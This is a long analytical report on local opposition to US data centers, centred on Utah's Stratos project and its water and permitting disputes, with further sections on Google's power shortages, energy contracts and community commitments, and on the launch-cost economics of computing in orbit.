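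The cause of a delay is also hard to identify. Up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could arrive late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). A project can face protests and a late transformer at the same time, and the transformer may be causing the delay. Outsiders can't easily check how Data Center Watch handles such cases, because it sells its project-level data.

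Heatmap's research service, Heatmap Pro, uses press reports, public records and project announcements for a narrower count that includes only cancellations after local opposition. It found 25 in 2025, representing at least 4.7 GW of demand, or about a quarter of the 17.4 GW of grid connections that data centers would need each year under the Berkeley forecast. Some of these projects were probably speculative too, and developers may have moved others elsewhere, so the country probably lost less than 4.7 GW of computing sites. But the figure is large enough to show that opposition is more than a nuisance to the industry.

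### How much developers still built

Construction reached a record while opposition grew. Capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of it vacant, according to the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). That left about 150 MW available, less than many developers want for a single campus. CBRE mainly tracks space that landlords lease to tenants, so its total leaves out many of the data centers that Google and other large companies build for themselves.

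Atlanta also overtook northern Virginia in construction. Developers can evidently still find places to build, even in a state where the next governor wants a pause. However, Vincent reported that local approvals had begun to limit where they build, as power and fiber-optic connections already did.

Local opposition is slow to affect construction figures because developers generally need zoning approval and permits before they start building. Most of the data centers under construction in early 2026 therefore won approval when fewer Americans opposed data centers. Campuses take about two years to build, so the refusals and moratoria of 2026 will mostly affect how much capacity opens in 2028 and later.

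## The Stratos data center in Utah

Stratos is a data center campus planned for Box Elder County in northwestern Utah. It came up in coverage of the data center backlash around the time of Suncatcher's launch. The developer is O'Leary Digital, co-founded by Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian businessman and an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*. As first proposed, the project covered 40,000 acres, nearly three times the area of Manhattan, and would have cost about $100 billion. Gas-fired power plants on the site would eventually have produced up to 9 GW, compared with the roughly 4 GW that all of Utah uses on average.

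### From a state vote to a county vote in ten days

O'Leary Digital avoided the usual request for a county rezoning by working with the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that Utah legislators created in 2007 to support military projects and economic development. State law exempts land in a MIDA project area from county zoning. MIDA can also use tax increment financing, which puts part of the extra property tax from a development toward its cost. In recent years, MIDA's board has also approved major projects at ski resorts, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says* (2026).

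According to the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, MIDA became involved because the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked it to find places for computing with an independent power supply. But the campus would also serve commercial AI and cloud computing, and some legislators later questioned how closely it was tied to the military.

MIDA's board approved the project area on 24 April 2026. Three days later, Commissioner Lee Perry said at a public meeting that the county commission had first learned of the project through "rumors" during the last legislative session (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). A MIDA official apologized at the same meeting for bringing county leaders in so late. The commissioners postponed their vote to 4 May, when they approved two resolutions in front of hundreds of people, most of them opposed.

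In one resolution, the county agreed to include the land in MIDA's project area. The other set out which services the county would provide and how it would share the revenue. The county expected $30 million a year in the early phases and up to $108 million once the campus was complete. It had also asked for $16.2 million up front to cover its expenses, and MIDA argued against this on O'Leary's behalf, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County wanted data center project money up front* (2026). The developer eventually committed to the full amount.

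The commissioners argued, in part, that cooperating would give local leaders some control over the development. But Dan Hemmert, MIDA's executive director, told legislators in October that the county "could have voted no, and the project area would not exist," according to KSL's *Lawmakers question head of MIDA over controversial Box Elder County data center*.

Neither vote allowed construction to start. The developer still needed an air permit, a change to a water right and several other state approvals, and the public could comment on many of these.

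### What residents objected to

Many residents complained that they had so little time to learn about the plan before the county voted. Hemmert told legislators that MIDA posts notices of its meetings on its own website and the state's public notice site. Representative James Dunnigan replied that this was inadequate because few people regularly visit MIDA's website.

Water was the residents' main concern about the campus, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The developer wanted to take about 1,900 acre-feet (roughly 620 million gallons) of water a year that a ranch had used for irrigation.

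The site lies north of the Great Salt Lake, which has no outlet and has shrunk as people have taken water from the streams that feed it. As the lake recedes, wind can blow dust containing arsenic and other metals from the exposed lakebed toward nearby cities. Residents feared that the campus would take water that would otherwise reach the lake.

State officials answered that the campus would cool its computers with sealed pipes and outside air, and would need about as much water as a large office complex. This method would save a great deal of water, but they said little about the power plants.

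The power plants also raised concerns about air quality. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, and northern Utah's valleys already trap pollution in winter. Modern gas plants running constantly at 7.5 GW would emit roughly 24 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. As of May, the developer had not taken the first step toward an air permit, so residents couldn't examine the pollution controls it would use.

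Some residents expected their electricity bills to rise. The governor's office said they would not, because the campus would generate all its own power. This is mostly persuasive, since other customers wouldn't have to pay for new power lines to serve a campus with no grid connection. The effect on gas prices is less certain. The plan relied on the Ruby Pipeline, according to *Box Elder County Delays Vote on 40,000-Acre Stratos Data Center Project* by the news aggregator Particle.news. Efficient gas plants generating 7.5 GW would burn about 1.1 billion cubic feet of gas a day, around three-quarters of the pipeline's capacity.

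### Paid protests, a petition and lawsuits

In Utah, anyone can file a formal protest against a water application for $15. O'Leary Digital applied to change the ranch's water right on 25 March and withdrew the application on 6 May, after many protests. It later withdrew a second application and didn't file a third until 15 October. The protests probably contributed to this delay of almost seven months, although the developer also used the time to prepare more detailed engineering studies.

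Opponents also tried to put the county's decision to a public vote. They filed three referendum applications in early May, but the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, rejected all of them, according to *Box Elder County residents won't get to vote on data center referendum* (Cabrera, 2026). The rejections stopped the effort before anyone could collect signatures. Hoodline (2026), citing KSL, reported that the group behind the effort, Box Elder Accountability Referendum (BEAR), would have needed about 5,422 valid signatures to qualify for the November ballot.

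BEAR sued on 3 June. Utah voters can use a referendum to overturn a legislative act, such as a new local law, but not an administrative act that carries out existing law. The county and O'Leary Digital say both resolutions were administrative, according to KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes*. In their view, the commissioners only agreed to a request from landowners and negotiated terms under the statute that governs MIDA. The case also depends on whether the county's approval is "irrevocable" under state law, according to *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (Banta, 2026).

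Hemmert's remark that the county could have voted no helps BEAR somewhat, because it suggests that the commissioners made a real policy choice. It doesn't settle the matter, since officials also exercise judgment in many administrative decisions. Even if BEAR wins, it would still have to collect the signatures within 45 days.

A second lawsuit challenges the approvals directly. Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and five unnamed residents asked a court in Salt Lake City to nullify the actions of both MIDA and the county. Several opponents also sued O'Leary personally. In October he faced another suit over his claims that Utahns fighting the project were "proxies for the Chinese government."

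Public pressure also led to new restrictions on other data centers. In June, six weeks after approving Stratos, the Box Elder commissioners unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data centers and their power plants in unincorporated areas. The moratorium exempted Stratos, according to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County passes moratorium on future data centers* (2026). Stratos also prompted neighboring Cache County to pause data centers, according to Marchant's *As data centers weigh on Utahns’ minds, another county has hit pause* (2026).

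### Half the land and the same power

Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, publicly asked O'Leary to cut the project by 75%, to about 10,000 acres. Adams also chaired the MIDA board, which had approved all 40,000 acres in April, and he was facing two challengers in a Republican primary. *O'Leary agrees to cut Stratos data center area in half* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that O'Leary at first said he wouldn't back down.

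On 4 June O'Leary agreed to remove 19,430 acres around Locomotive Springs, a wetland area near the lake, and another 620 acres near Interstate 80. The removals total 20,050 acres, or 50.1% of the original project area, and leave 19,950 acres.

Some reports nevertheless gave the remaining size as 10,000 acres, but that number refers to the campus alone. Banta reported in *Kevin O’Leary to scale back Utah project* that O'Leary said the campus would probably cover 10,000 acres or less. The rest of the project area would hold open land and possibly solar panels or batteries. O'Leary's letter also mentioned a "broader expansion area" for advanced manufacturing and defense companies, so the land outside the campus might not all stay empty.

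Adams said the agreement reduced the "overall effective size" of the project area by 75%. The 75% figure comes from comparing the entire project area before the agreement with only the campus afterward. The governor's office had already said in May that most of the 40,000 acres would remain undeveloped and that the data center would occupy "a fraction" of them. The campus may therefore have shrunk by much less than 75%, or not at all.

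| Measure | Before the agreement | After the agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project area | 40,000 acres | 19,950 acres | Down 50% |
| Campus inside it | "A fraction" of the area | About 10,000 acres or less | Unknown |
| Power at full build-out | 7.5 GW, or up to 9 GW | 7.5 GW, or up to 9 GW | No clear reduction |

The project's planned power did not clearly fall when its land area did. In April, Particle.news gave 7.5 GW as the requirement for the complete campus, and other reports that spring put the long-term maximum at 9 GW. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* reported that the October water application again described 7.5 GW, in fifteen blocks of 500 MW. Later that month, KSL was still reporting plans for up to 9 GW. Because both figures were in circulation before the water application, the difference between them does not establish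 that planned power was cut by one-sixth.

The developer agreed to limit the first phase of power generation to 1.5 GW after feedback from Governor Spencer Cox. This does not lower the eventual total. The smaller project area would probably help the wetlands around Locomotive Springs, but it does little about air pollution, which depends on how much gas the plants burn.

Despite the concession, Adams lost the primary later in June after the data center became a central issue in the campaign. KSL's *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash aimed at Sen. Adams* reported that O'Leary Digital was continuing with the project anyway.

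### The October water application

The new application covers a right to divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year for irrigation at Bar H Ranch, down from just over 1,900 in the earlier attempts. Diversion is the water a user takes from a stream, and depletion is the part that does not return to it, usually because it evaporates. *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water* (Banta, 2026) reported that the complete campus would divert about 1,215 acre-feet a year and return about 229, leaving a depletion of 987. This depletion is about 880,000 gallons a day.

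This is far more water than a large office complex would use. The application lists 4,850 employees, who would need about 73,000 gallons a day at a typical 15 gallons each. The rest would go to uses such as power generation and 154 acres of landscaping.

O'Leary Digital says the campus would still consume less water than the ranch does now. The company also proposes a 2.5-mile pipeline to carry unused water toward the edge of the ranch nearest the lake. Its chief executive, Paul Palandjian, says very little of the ranch's irrigation water leaves the property today, so the change would send more water toward the lake. This could be true, but the developer acknowledges it doesn't know how much of the pipeline's water would reach the lake.

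Five environmental groups dispute the benefit, according to KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*. Their lawyers point out that the ranch uses the water seasonally, while the campus would need it all year. The state's Division of Wildlife Resources also protested, saying the change appeared to enlarge the water right and could harm wildlife and the division's own water rights during a severe drought.

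The effect on the lake as a whole would be small. Even if all 987 acre-feet would otherwise have reached the lake, the loss would be less than 0.05% of the more than 2 million acre-feet that evaporate from it each year. The effect on nearby springs and wetlands could be much more serious. Many small withdrawals over the years also helped shrink the lake.

Ben Abbott, an ecologist who directs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, doubts that the developer can generate so much power with so little water. If the plants ran constantly at 7.5 GW, the whole site would consume about 5 gallons per megawatt-hour. A gas plant with ordinary cooling towers uses around 200. But some air-cooled gas plants use only a few gallons, so Abbott goes too far in saying that no comparable combined-cycle plant exists anywhere. Air cooling costs more and reduces output on hot days, so it may appeal less to the developer.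 In its October application, the developer had not settled on a type of power plant, so the state can't yet be sure that the water figure is realistic.

### Where the project stood in December 2026

In July MIDA said it had paused its board's work on Stratos, while O'Leary said the project was moving "full steam ahead." Both statements could be true, because O'Leary Digital could continue its engineering and prepare permit applications without new board votes. Palandjian said in October that the project was "not on hold," according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

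MIDA lost political support in the meantime. In August Cox called the approval process "not good" and said MIDA needed major reform, although as governor he appoints five members of its board. Mike Schultz, the speaker of the Utah House, said in November that MIDA should not decide on new data centers, according to KSL's *A 'huge mistake'*. Legislators are planning more data center rules that could affect Stratos.

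Opponents filed more than 900 formal protests, signed by thousands of people, against the new water application by the 1 December deadline, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). Some protests used text copied from activism apps, while law firms, environmental groups and a major canal company sent detailed objections. Teresa Wilhelmsen, the state engineer, must base her decision on Utah water law, including factors such as the available supply, other people's water rights and the public welfare, rather than on the number of protests. She expects to hold a hearing, and a decision can take up to 18 months. Either side can then go to court.

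The lawsuits over the referendum and the approvals were unresolved in October, and voters did not get to vote on the two resolutions in November. The Tribune reported in December that litigation was pending.

O'Leary Digital had raised $20 million by October and was seeking another $30 million, which together would be 0.05% of a $100 billion project. Developers often spend a small amount on engineering and permits before they borrow for construction, so a small sum at this stage doesn't mean the project will fail. Lenders will probably want signed tenants and a secure water supply before they finance construction. In June, O'Leary referred to five tenants without naming them. The company had also secured about 11,000 acres through purchase agreements, a little over half of the reduced project area.

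### What Stratos says about the two pressures

Stratos is not a Google project. It also offers little evidence about strain on the grid, because a campus that generated all its own power would not add to the utilities' peak load.

The case is better evidence of how much public consent matters. MIDA and the county approved the project area within ten days, but the developer still needed permits, and the permitting process gave opponents a formal role. Opponents also objected to the rushed approval process, and this contributed to lawsuits that could undo the approvals. A slower process might not have won over people worried about the lake, but it would have given opponents fewer grounds to challenge how officials made the decision.

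Opponents had not stopped Stratos by December, but they had helped to halve the project area, delay the water application and defeat one of the state's most powerful politicians. It is not yet clear whether they will also reduce the amount of computing, since the project had little financing and might have struggled even without a protest.

Generating power on site would avoid the electricity shortage, but it made local approval harder to win because the company had to persuade its neighbors to accept a very large power plant as well as a data center.

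## Google's own power supply and local disputes

Google's data centers used about 42 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, 38% more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). That is an average draw of about 4.8 GW. They used 14.4 TWh in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*, so their consumption almost tripled between 2020 and 2025.

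Data centers account for nearly all of Google's electricity use. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that they used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. This is an average of 1.35 GW of extra load over the year. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google called the 37% rise in its total electricity demand its largest load growth ever.

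Google's emissions and water use also reached record levels, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). In *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, Holmberg (2026) reports that Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, said the company was building AI infrastructure faster than the grid was getting cleaner. Brandt was describing a shortage of clean power, not of power overall. Google's electricity use rose 38% in one year, so the company could still connect a lot of new load in 2025, though perhaps less than it wanted.

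### What executives have said about limits

Google's executives have said that electricity limits the company's growth. On an investor call on 20 November 2025, sixteen days after Google unveiled Suncatcher, the company's head of energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, named access to power capacity as the first bottleneck (Alphabet, 2025). Some places have enough power plants but no spare capacity on the power lines, some have the reverse problem, and some lack both.

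Corio also described a shortage of electricians. Nearly 10,000 leave the trade in the United States each year and only 7,000 join, while new data centers and factories will need an estimated 130,000 more by 2030.

In January 2026 Marsden Hanna, who works on Google's sustainability and climate policy, called transmission the biggest obstacle to connecting data centers. Hanna said one utility had told Google it would need 12 years just to study a connection. That must be an extreme case, and Google can usually look for another site, but no developer could plan a campus around a 12-year wait.

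On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, an analyst asked what kept the executives up at night. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, answered that the top question was computing capacity, and listed power, land and supply chains as constraints on it. In April 2026, on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, he said that revenue from Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

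Neither remark shows whether power holds Google back more than chips do. Google has started selling TPUs to a few customers who run them in their own data centers, but this is only a weak clue. A company short only of chips would have good reason to keep them, but the sales bring in money and, according to Pichai, also give Google economies of scale.

Executives have said less about local opposition. On another call with investors, published by Alphabet (2026) on 12 November 2026, Corio said that demand for computing had "collided with grid and supply chain constraints" and that public sentiment had shifted noticeably. When the moderator asked how Google was managing the risk of local moratoria and delays, Corio listed commitments to communities but did not say that refusals or moratoria had slowed Google's expansion. Google has publicly acknowledged the limit on electricity much more clearly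 than any limit from local opposition, although a company has reason to play down that risk to its investors, and "land" in Pichai's list could include zoning.

Corio did not mention computing in orbit on either call. When the moderator asked about future energy technologies in 2025, Corio talked about geothermal power, long-lasting batteries, nuclear fission and fusion. This suggests that Google's energy team isn't counting on computing in orbit to relieve power shortages. It doesn't show that Suncatcher is unrelated to the shortages, because the calls were about powering data centers on Earth.

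### Disputes over Google's data centers

Google lost a dispute in Franklin Township, on the southeast side of Indianapolis. It wanted the city to rezone about 468 acres, much of it farmland, for a data center campus costing more than $1 billion. Residents objected to the amount of water and electricity the campus would use and to the loss of the land. A lawyer for Google withdrew the proposal on 22 September 2025, shortly before the City-County Council was due to vote.

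Google unveiled Suncatcher six weeks after the defeat. That was too little time to design satellite clusters, test chips for radiation and arrange a mission with Planet, so the defeat can't have prompted the project.

Google has so far won the votes on its project in Hermantown, Minnesota. The original proposal called for up to 1.8 million square feet of buildings, about seven times the size of a typical data center building in Virginia. When the plan became public in 2025, the developer didn't name the company that would use the site, and residents complained of secrecy. In October 2026 the project still faced three lawsuits that could overturn the council's approval.

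Google has also met resistance abroad, mostly over water. In the Cerrillos area of Santiago, Chile, it planned a $200 million data center that could have drawn 169 liters of groundwater a second during a long drought. An environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in February 2024 and required Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google abandoned the design and said it would start again with air cooling.

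Google broke ground on a data center with a similar air-cooled design in Horndal, Sweden, on 2 June 2026, according to PPC Land. Residents had worried for years that a data center there would take water from a nearby lake. These two cases give reason to doubt Public First's claim that opposition to data centers is uniquely American, although neither involved a national backlash like the one in the United States.

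Switching from water cooling to air cooling can settle a dispute over water. Corio said Google considers water cooling only where the local supply is healthy and uses air elsewhere. Air cooling needs more electricity, so it slightly worsens the electricity shortage where the grid has little spare capacity.

### Using less power at peak hours

Google has responded to the power shortage partly by reducing its own electricity use when the grid is under strain. Its software can delay non-urgent work or send it to a data center in another region. Google did this in Europe during the 2022 energy crisis and during three grid emergencies in Nebraska in 2024. In 2025 it signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extended the practice to machine learning.

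By November 2026, Google had agreed to 1 GW of such cuts in long-term contracts with several American utilities. Corio said this flexibility lets the company connect to power faster. One gigawatt is about a fifth of the average power all Google's data centers drew in 2025, though some of the contracts may cover sites that are not yet running.

Google would lose little computing if the cuts were as rare as in the Duke researchers' smallest scenario, equivalent to a full shutdown for 22 hours a year. It would give up 22 gigawatt-hours, or 0.05% of the electricity its data centers used in 2025. Google is limited more by how much of the work can be delayed.

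Google also pays for virtual power plants, which are large groups of homes and businesses that agree to cut their demand, or draw on their own batteries, when the grid needs it. In October 2026 Google expanded an agreement with Voltus, which organizes such groups, from a 100 MW pilot to 1 GW in PJM's region. If PJM gave Google credit for the full 1 GW, it would cover about 15% of the shortfall in the July 2026 capacity auction. The agreement is to build that capacity, so much of it probably doesn't exist yet.

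Google is also working with CTC Global, which makes wires that can carry more current on existing towers. Corio said that replacing a line's wires could double its capacity within months, at about half the cost of rebuilding the line. Tapestry, another Alphabet project, is developing AI tools to help PJM process applications from new power plants. Both measures could shorten the wait for power, though neither gives Google its own supply.

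### Buying and building power plants

Most of Google's energy deals are power purchase agreements, in which it promises to buy a new plant's output for many years. The promise helps the plant's owner borrow money to build it. The plant usually feeds the grid rather than a particular data center, so the contract adds to the total supply but does not guarantee that a Google site can get a grid connection.

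Google's *2026 Environmental Report* says the company contracted more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. The 12 GW is the plants' maximum output. If they are mostly wind and solar farms and average 30% of that maximum, they will produce about 31 TWh a year, more than two and a half times the growth in Google's data centers' electricity use in 2025. But they won't always produce it when the grid needs it most.

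Google has therefore also contracted for sources that can run around the clock. The table lists the main ones Corio described, with any planned dates the developers had announced.

| Source | Power | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Duane Arnold nuclear plant, Iowa | 615 MW | NextEra must restart a reactor that closed in 2020, planned for early 2029 |
| Kairos Power small reactors | 500 MW by 2035 | Kairos must build a new type of reactor, starting with one in Tennessee planned for 2030 |
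| Vogtle and Hatch nuclear plants, Georgia | 96 MW | Georgia Power must upgrade working reactors to produce more |
| Fervo geothermal project, Nevada | 115 MW | Fervo must drill and connect the wells |
| Gas plant with carbon capture, Illinois | 400 MW | The developer must build the plant and store about 90% of its carbon dioxide underground |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Virginia | 200 MW | The company must make fusion power work commercially, planned for the early 2030s |

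The nuclear fission and geothermal projects total 1.3 GW, slightly less than the load Google's data centers added in 2025. Most of that power won't arrive before 2029. Google's first geothermal project with Fervo is already running, but it produces only a few megawatts. Fervo fractures hot rock deep underground and pumps water through it to bring up the heat, which makes geothermal power possible in places without natural hot springs.

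These deals matter more for the 2030s than for the present shortage. Google's "order book" agreement with Kairos commits Google to several reactors at once. Each reactor should cost less than the last if Kairos learns from building them, although nuclear projects have often failed to deliver such savings.

The purchase of Intersect could help sooner. Intersect develops data centers together with new power plants. Alphabet announced the purchase in December 2025, for $4.75 billion plus debt, and completed it in March 2026. It said that Intersect would have 10.8 GW of power online or in development by 2028. Projects "in development" may still lack permits or equipment, so much less power could be available by then. Even so, the purchase is by far the largest source of power among Google's recent deals, and it gives the company direct control over construction schedules.

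Google generated only 0.02 TWh at its own sites in 2025, about 0.05% of its supply, New Project Media reported. That is an average of just over 2 MW. Corio called on-site power a "bridge" that can get a data center running sooner, and said Google prefers the grid in the long run because a shared system is cheaper and more reliable. Google's purchase of Intersect suggests that the on-site share will grow. If the new plants burn gas, Google can expect some of the objections that Stratos met in Utah.

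### Promises to host communities

Google says it pays for all the electricity its data centers use and for the direct cost of connecting them. But its data centers can still raise household bills through PJM's capacity auction. Google has committed to bringing new power plants to such markets, which addresses that problem provided the plants open at about the same time as the data centers.

In states where utilities own their power plants, Google has agreed to special contracts. One type, like Dominion's large-load tariff in Virginia, includes minimum payments. Under another, the Clean Transition Tariff, Google pays the extra cost of sources such as Fervo's geothermal plant so that the utility's other customers don't have to.

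Corio cited utilities' estimates that other customers would benefit financially. Entergy Arkansas expects its agreement with Google to save its 738,000 customers more than $2.1 billion, or about $2,850 each in total. Xcel Energy expects a net benefit of $1.1 billion in Minnesota from 2028 to 2043. These estimates are plausible where a large customer helps pay for the existing grid, but they come from the models of utilities that profit from serving Google. They also depend on Google using and paying for power as planned for many years.

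Google also pays for insulation and other efficiency work in homes near its data centers. Participating households in the Carolinas saved $545 to $729 a year, according to Corio. In November 2025, Google announced a $30 million fund for similar work in Texas. If the work cost $10,000 per home, the fund would cover 3,000 homes, so most households in the state would see no difference.

Google has committed to paying full property tax on land and buildings at new campuses, but Corio did not mention taxes on the equipment inside. This omission limits the value of the commitment, since about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers, which many states exempt from sales tax. Host communities should therefore ask about equipment taxes too.

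Google has made bigger changes to how it approaches communities. It no longer signs nondisclosure agreements with state and local governments, and it identifies itself at the first application or public meeting, whichever comes earlier. It also holds town halls and sets up local advisory councils. These changes address the complaint about secrecy in Hermantown and require little from Google, but they would not have satisfied people in Franklin Township who wanted to keep the farmland.

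### What Google spends on Earth and in orbit

Alphabet's capital spending, which pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, was $91.4 billion in 2025. In May, Pichai forecast spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for 2026. In July, the chief financial officer raised the forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet上调全年资本开支预期* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. That was more than its businesses brought in, so it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. To meet its plan, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter. Google is evidently still finding sites on the ground for new computing, whatever difficulties it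 has with power and permits.

Google has not published a budget for Suncatcher. NPR reported that Beals and a "small team" are working on it. If the prototype and the two satellites due in 2027 cost $100 million together, which seems like a high estimate, that would equal less than five hours of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter.

The difference in power is even larger. Google would have had to launch about 3,700 satellites like the first prototype every day of 2025 to supply the load its data centers added that year.

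## What computing in orbit would relieve, and at what cost

A satellite makes its own electricity, so a data center in orbit would not need a grid connection or push up the price in PJM's capacity auction. It also would not need a county board to rezone land. But its owner would have to pay for launches and run chips that technicians could not reach, and some people also oppose satellites.

### How much sunlight a satellite collects

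Google says a solar panel in orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy as one at a middle latitude on Earth. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a panel receives 1,361 watts of sunlight per square meter almost continuously. The strongest sunlight on the ground delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, and a mid-latitude panel collects the equivalent of only about four hours of that a day, or 17% of the time. This averages 170 watts per square meter, one-eighth as much as in orbit.

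The advantage is smaller where developers prefer to build solar farms. Desert panels that turn to follow the Sun can collect the equivalent of full sunlight for 30% of the year, which lowers the ratio to about 4.5. The advantage of orbit may be greater than this ratio because output there is steady, while a solar-powered data center on the ground would need batteries at night and another power source during cloudy weeks.

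*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper Google released with the project, assumes solar cells that turn 22% of sunlight into electricity and cover 90% of a panel. Such a panel produces about 270 watts per square meter in orbit. Supplying 1 GW would take 3.7 square kilometers of panels, slightly more than the area of Central Park in New York. The same average output on the ground would take about 30 square kilometers.

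Supplying 1 GW would take 10,000 satellites if each produced 100 kW, which would require about 370 square meters of panels per satellite. Assuming 100 kW is generous, because Google's prototype produces 1 kW and, according to the researchers, a recent Starlink internet satellite produces 28 kW. SpaceX was operating about 10,000 satellites in March 2026, after almost seven years of Starlink launches.

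### Google's comparison of launch and electricity costs

Sunlight is free in orbit, but solar panels have to be launched there, so the researchers treated the launch cost as the equivalent of an electricity bill. A Starlink v2 mini satellite weighs 575 kilograms, so launching one at $200 per kilogram would cost $115,000. Spread over its 28 kW of power and a five-year life, that is about $810 per kilowatt per year.

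By Google's figures, a data center on Earth pays 6 to 25 cents per kWh and uses 9% to 40% more electricity than its computers alone, so powering a kilowatt of computing costs $570 to $3,000 a year. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost $810 per kilowatt per year, which is within that range. But companies usually build large campuses where electricity is cheap, so the low end is the fairer comparison, and launch would cost about 40% more than that.

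Estimates of the current launch price vary widely. The researchers used $3,600 per kilogram, the price on a reusable Falcon 9, while Michigan Public reported about $1,000. Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, used roughly $1,500 in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The table applies Google's method to several prices.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt per year | Launch cost for 1 GW |
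|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | $14,700 | $74 billion |
| $1,500 | $6,100 | $30 billion |
| $300 | $1,200 | $6 billion |
| $200 | $810 | $4 billion |

The researchers think a launch price of $200 per kilogram is plausible by the mid-2030s. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. The researchers start from $1,800 per kilogram and 400 metric tons launched, roughly where SpaceX stood when it introduced the Falcon Heavy rocket. Reaching $200 would take almost ten doublings, to a total of about 370,000 metric tons. SpaceX would have to fly Starship, its much larger new rocket, about 180 times a year for ten years. At a total of 104,000 metric tons, the price would fall to about $300 per kilogram.

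The price seems to have fallen more slowly than Google's curve predicts since the Falcon Heavy arrived. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, which would weigh 2,600 metric tons even if all were the light early model. On Google's curve, launching that much mass should have brought the price below $1,000, but none of the three estimates is that low. SpaceX's costs may have fallen further than its prices, because it has little competition. The researchers cite estimates that as much as 75% of the price is profit. Lower costs help SpaceX launch its own satellites, but Google has to pay the price SpaceX charges.

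The paper's second method starts from the published plans for Starship. If SpaceX reused each part ten times, launches would cost the company less than $60 per kilogram, and customers would pay less than $250 per kilogram even at the highest estimated profit margin. This calculation relies on the rocket performing as planned rather than on past prices.

For the satellite, the comparison counts only launch, which leaves out most of the cost, including building the panels, radiators and lasers and running ground stations. It also omits the buildings and cooling equipment of a data center on Earth, and the chips that both kinds need. The comparison uses a Starlink satellite, which relays internet traffic, and a satellite full of TPUs might weigh more per kilowatt because it would need larger radiators. OneWeb's satellites are lighter than Starlink's but produce far less power for their weight,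 so the same method gives $7,500 per kilowatt per year for them even at a launch price of $200 per kilogram.

The researchers say their analysis is not a full economic study. Beals's summary for Google's research blog is less careful, because it compares energy costs on Earth with the cost of "launching and operating" a data center in space, although the calculation includes no operating costs.

### Why speed matters more than cheap power

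Free electricity would save an AI company little compared with what it spends on equipment. At $60 per MWh, electricity for a campus drawing 1 GW all year costs about $526 million. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that the investor Jim Chanos put the cost of 1 GW of computing in orbit at $5 trillion, based on a Google executive's remark that orbit could cost 100 times as much as the ground. That implies a cost of about $50 billion on Earth. If servers account for 60% of that, as they do in Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, they cost $30 billion.

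If the servers last five years and everything else lasts twenty, the campus costs about $7 billion a year before electricity, and the power bill adds 7%. A company would not move its computers into space to save so little, particularly if the satellites cost more than the buildings they replace.

Getting power sooner is worth much more than saving on electricity. SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors in October 2026 that new computing pays for itself in less than a year at current rental rates, according to TechRadar. At that rate, a $50 billion campus would earn enough to cover its annual power bill in under four days. SpaceX has an interest in giving an optimistic figure, but even if the campus took five years to earn back its cost, one month's revenue would still exceed a year's electricity bill. A delay postpones most of this income rather than eliminating it, though chips lose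 value as newer ones arrive.

This argument fits remarks by Corio, Google's head of energy, at a conference that autumn. Corio said that the United States has enough power and that the real bottlenecks are permits and the studies that precede a grid connection. Corio was arguing for fixing those problems on the ground. But if permission is harder to get than electricity, orbit has some appeal even when power there is expensive, because a data center there needs neither a county's approval nor a utility's study.

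Orbit is faster only if someone can build and launch enough satellites. At the Starlink satellite's weight per kilowatt, satellites supplying 1 GW would weigh about 20,500 metric tons, and launching them would take just over 100 Starship flights carrying 200 metric tons each. The 180 flights a year in Google's projection could add about 1.75 GW annually if they carried nothing else. The Berkeley forecast implies that American data centers' average draw will grow by almost 9 GW a year through 2030. Supplying that growth from orbit would take about 900 flights a year, and more once the first satellites wore out and needed replacing.

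Developers can also avoid the grid by generating their own power on Earth. Parrack and Moorhouse point out that companies already install gas turbines at their sites, and could combine gas with solar panels and batteries. This costs more than grid power, and turbine makers have backlogs of several years. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and beat every current source on Earth at about $50. Off-grid power is the right comparison for a company that wants power quickly. Under that comparison, the case for orbit depends partly on local opposition, because a large gas plant can attract many objections, as the plan for Stratos in Utah shows.

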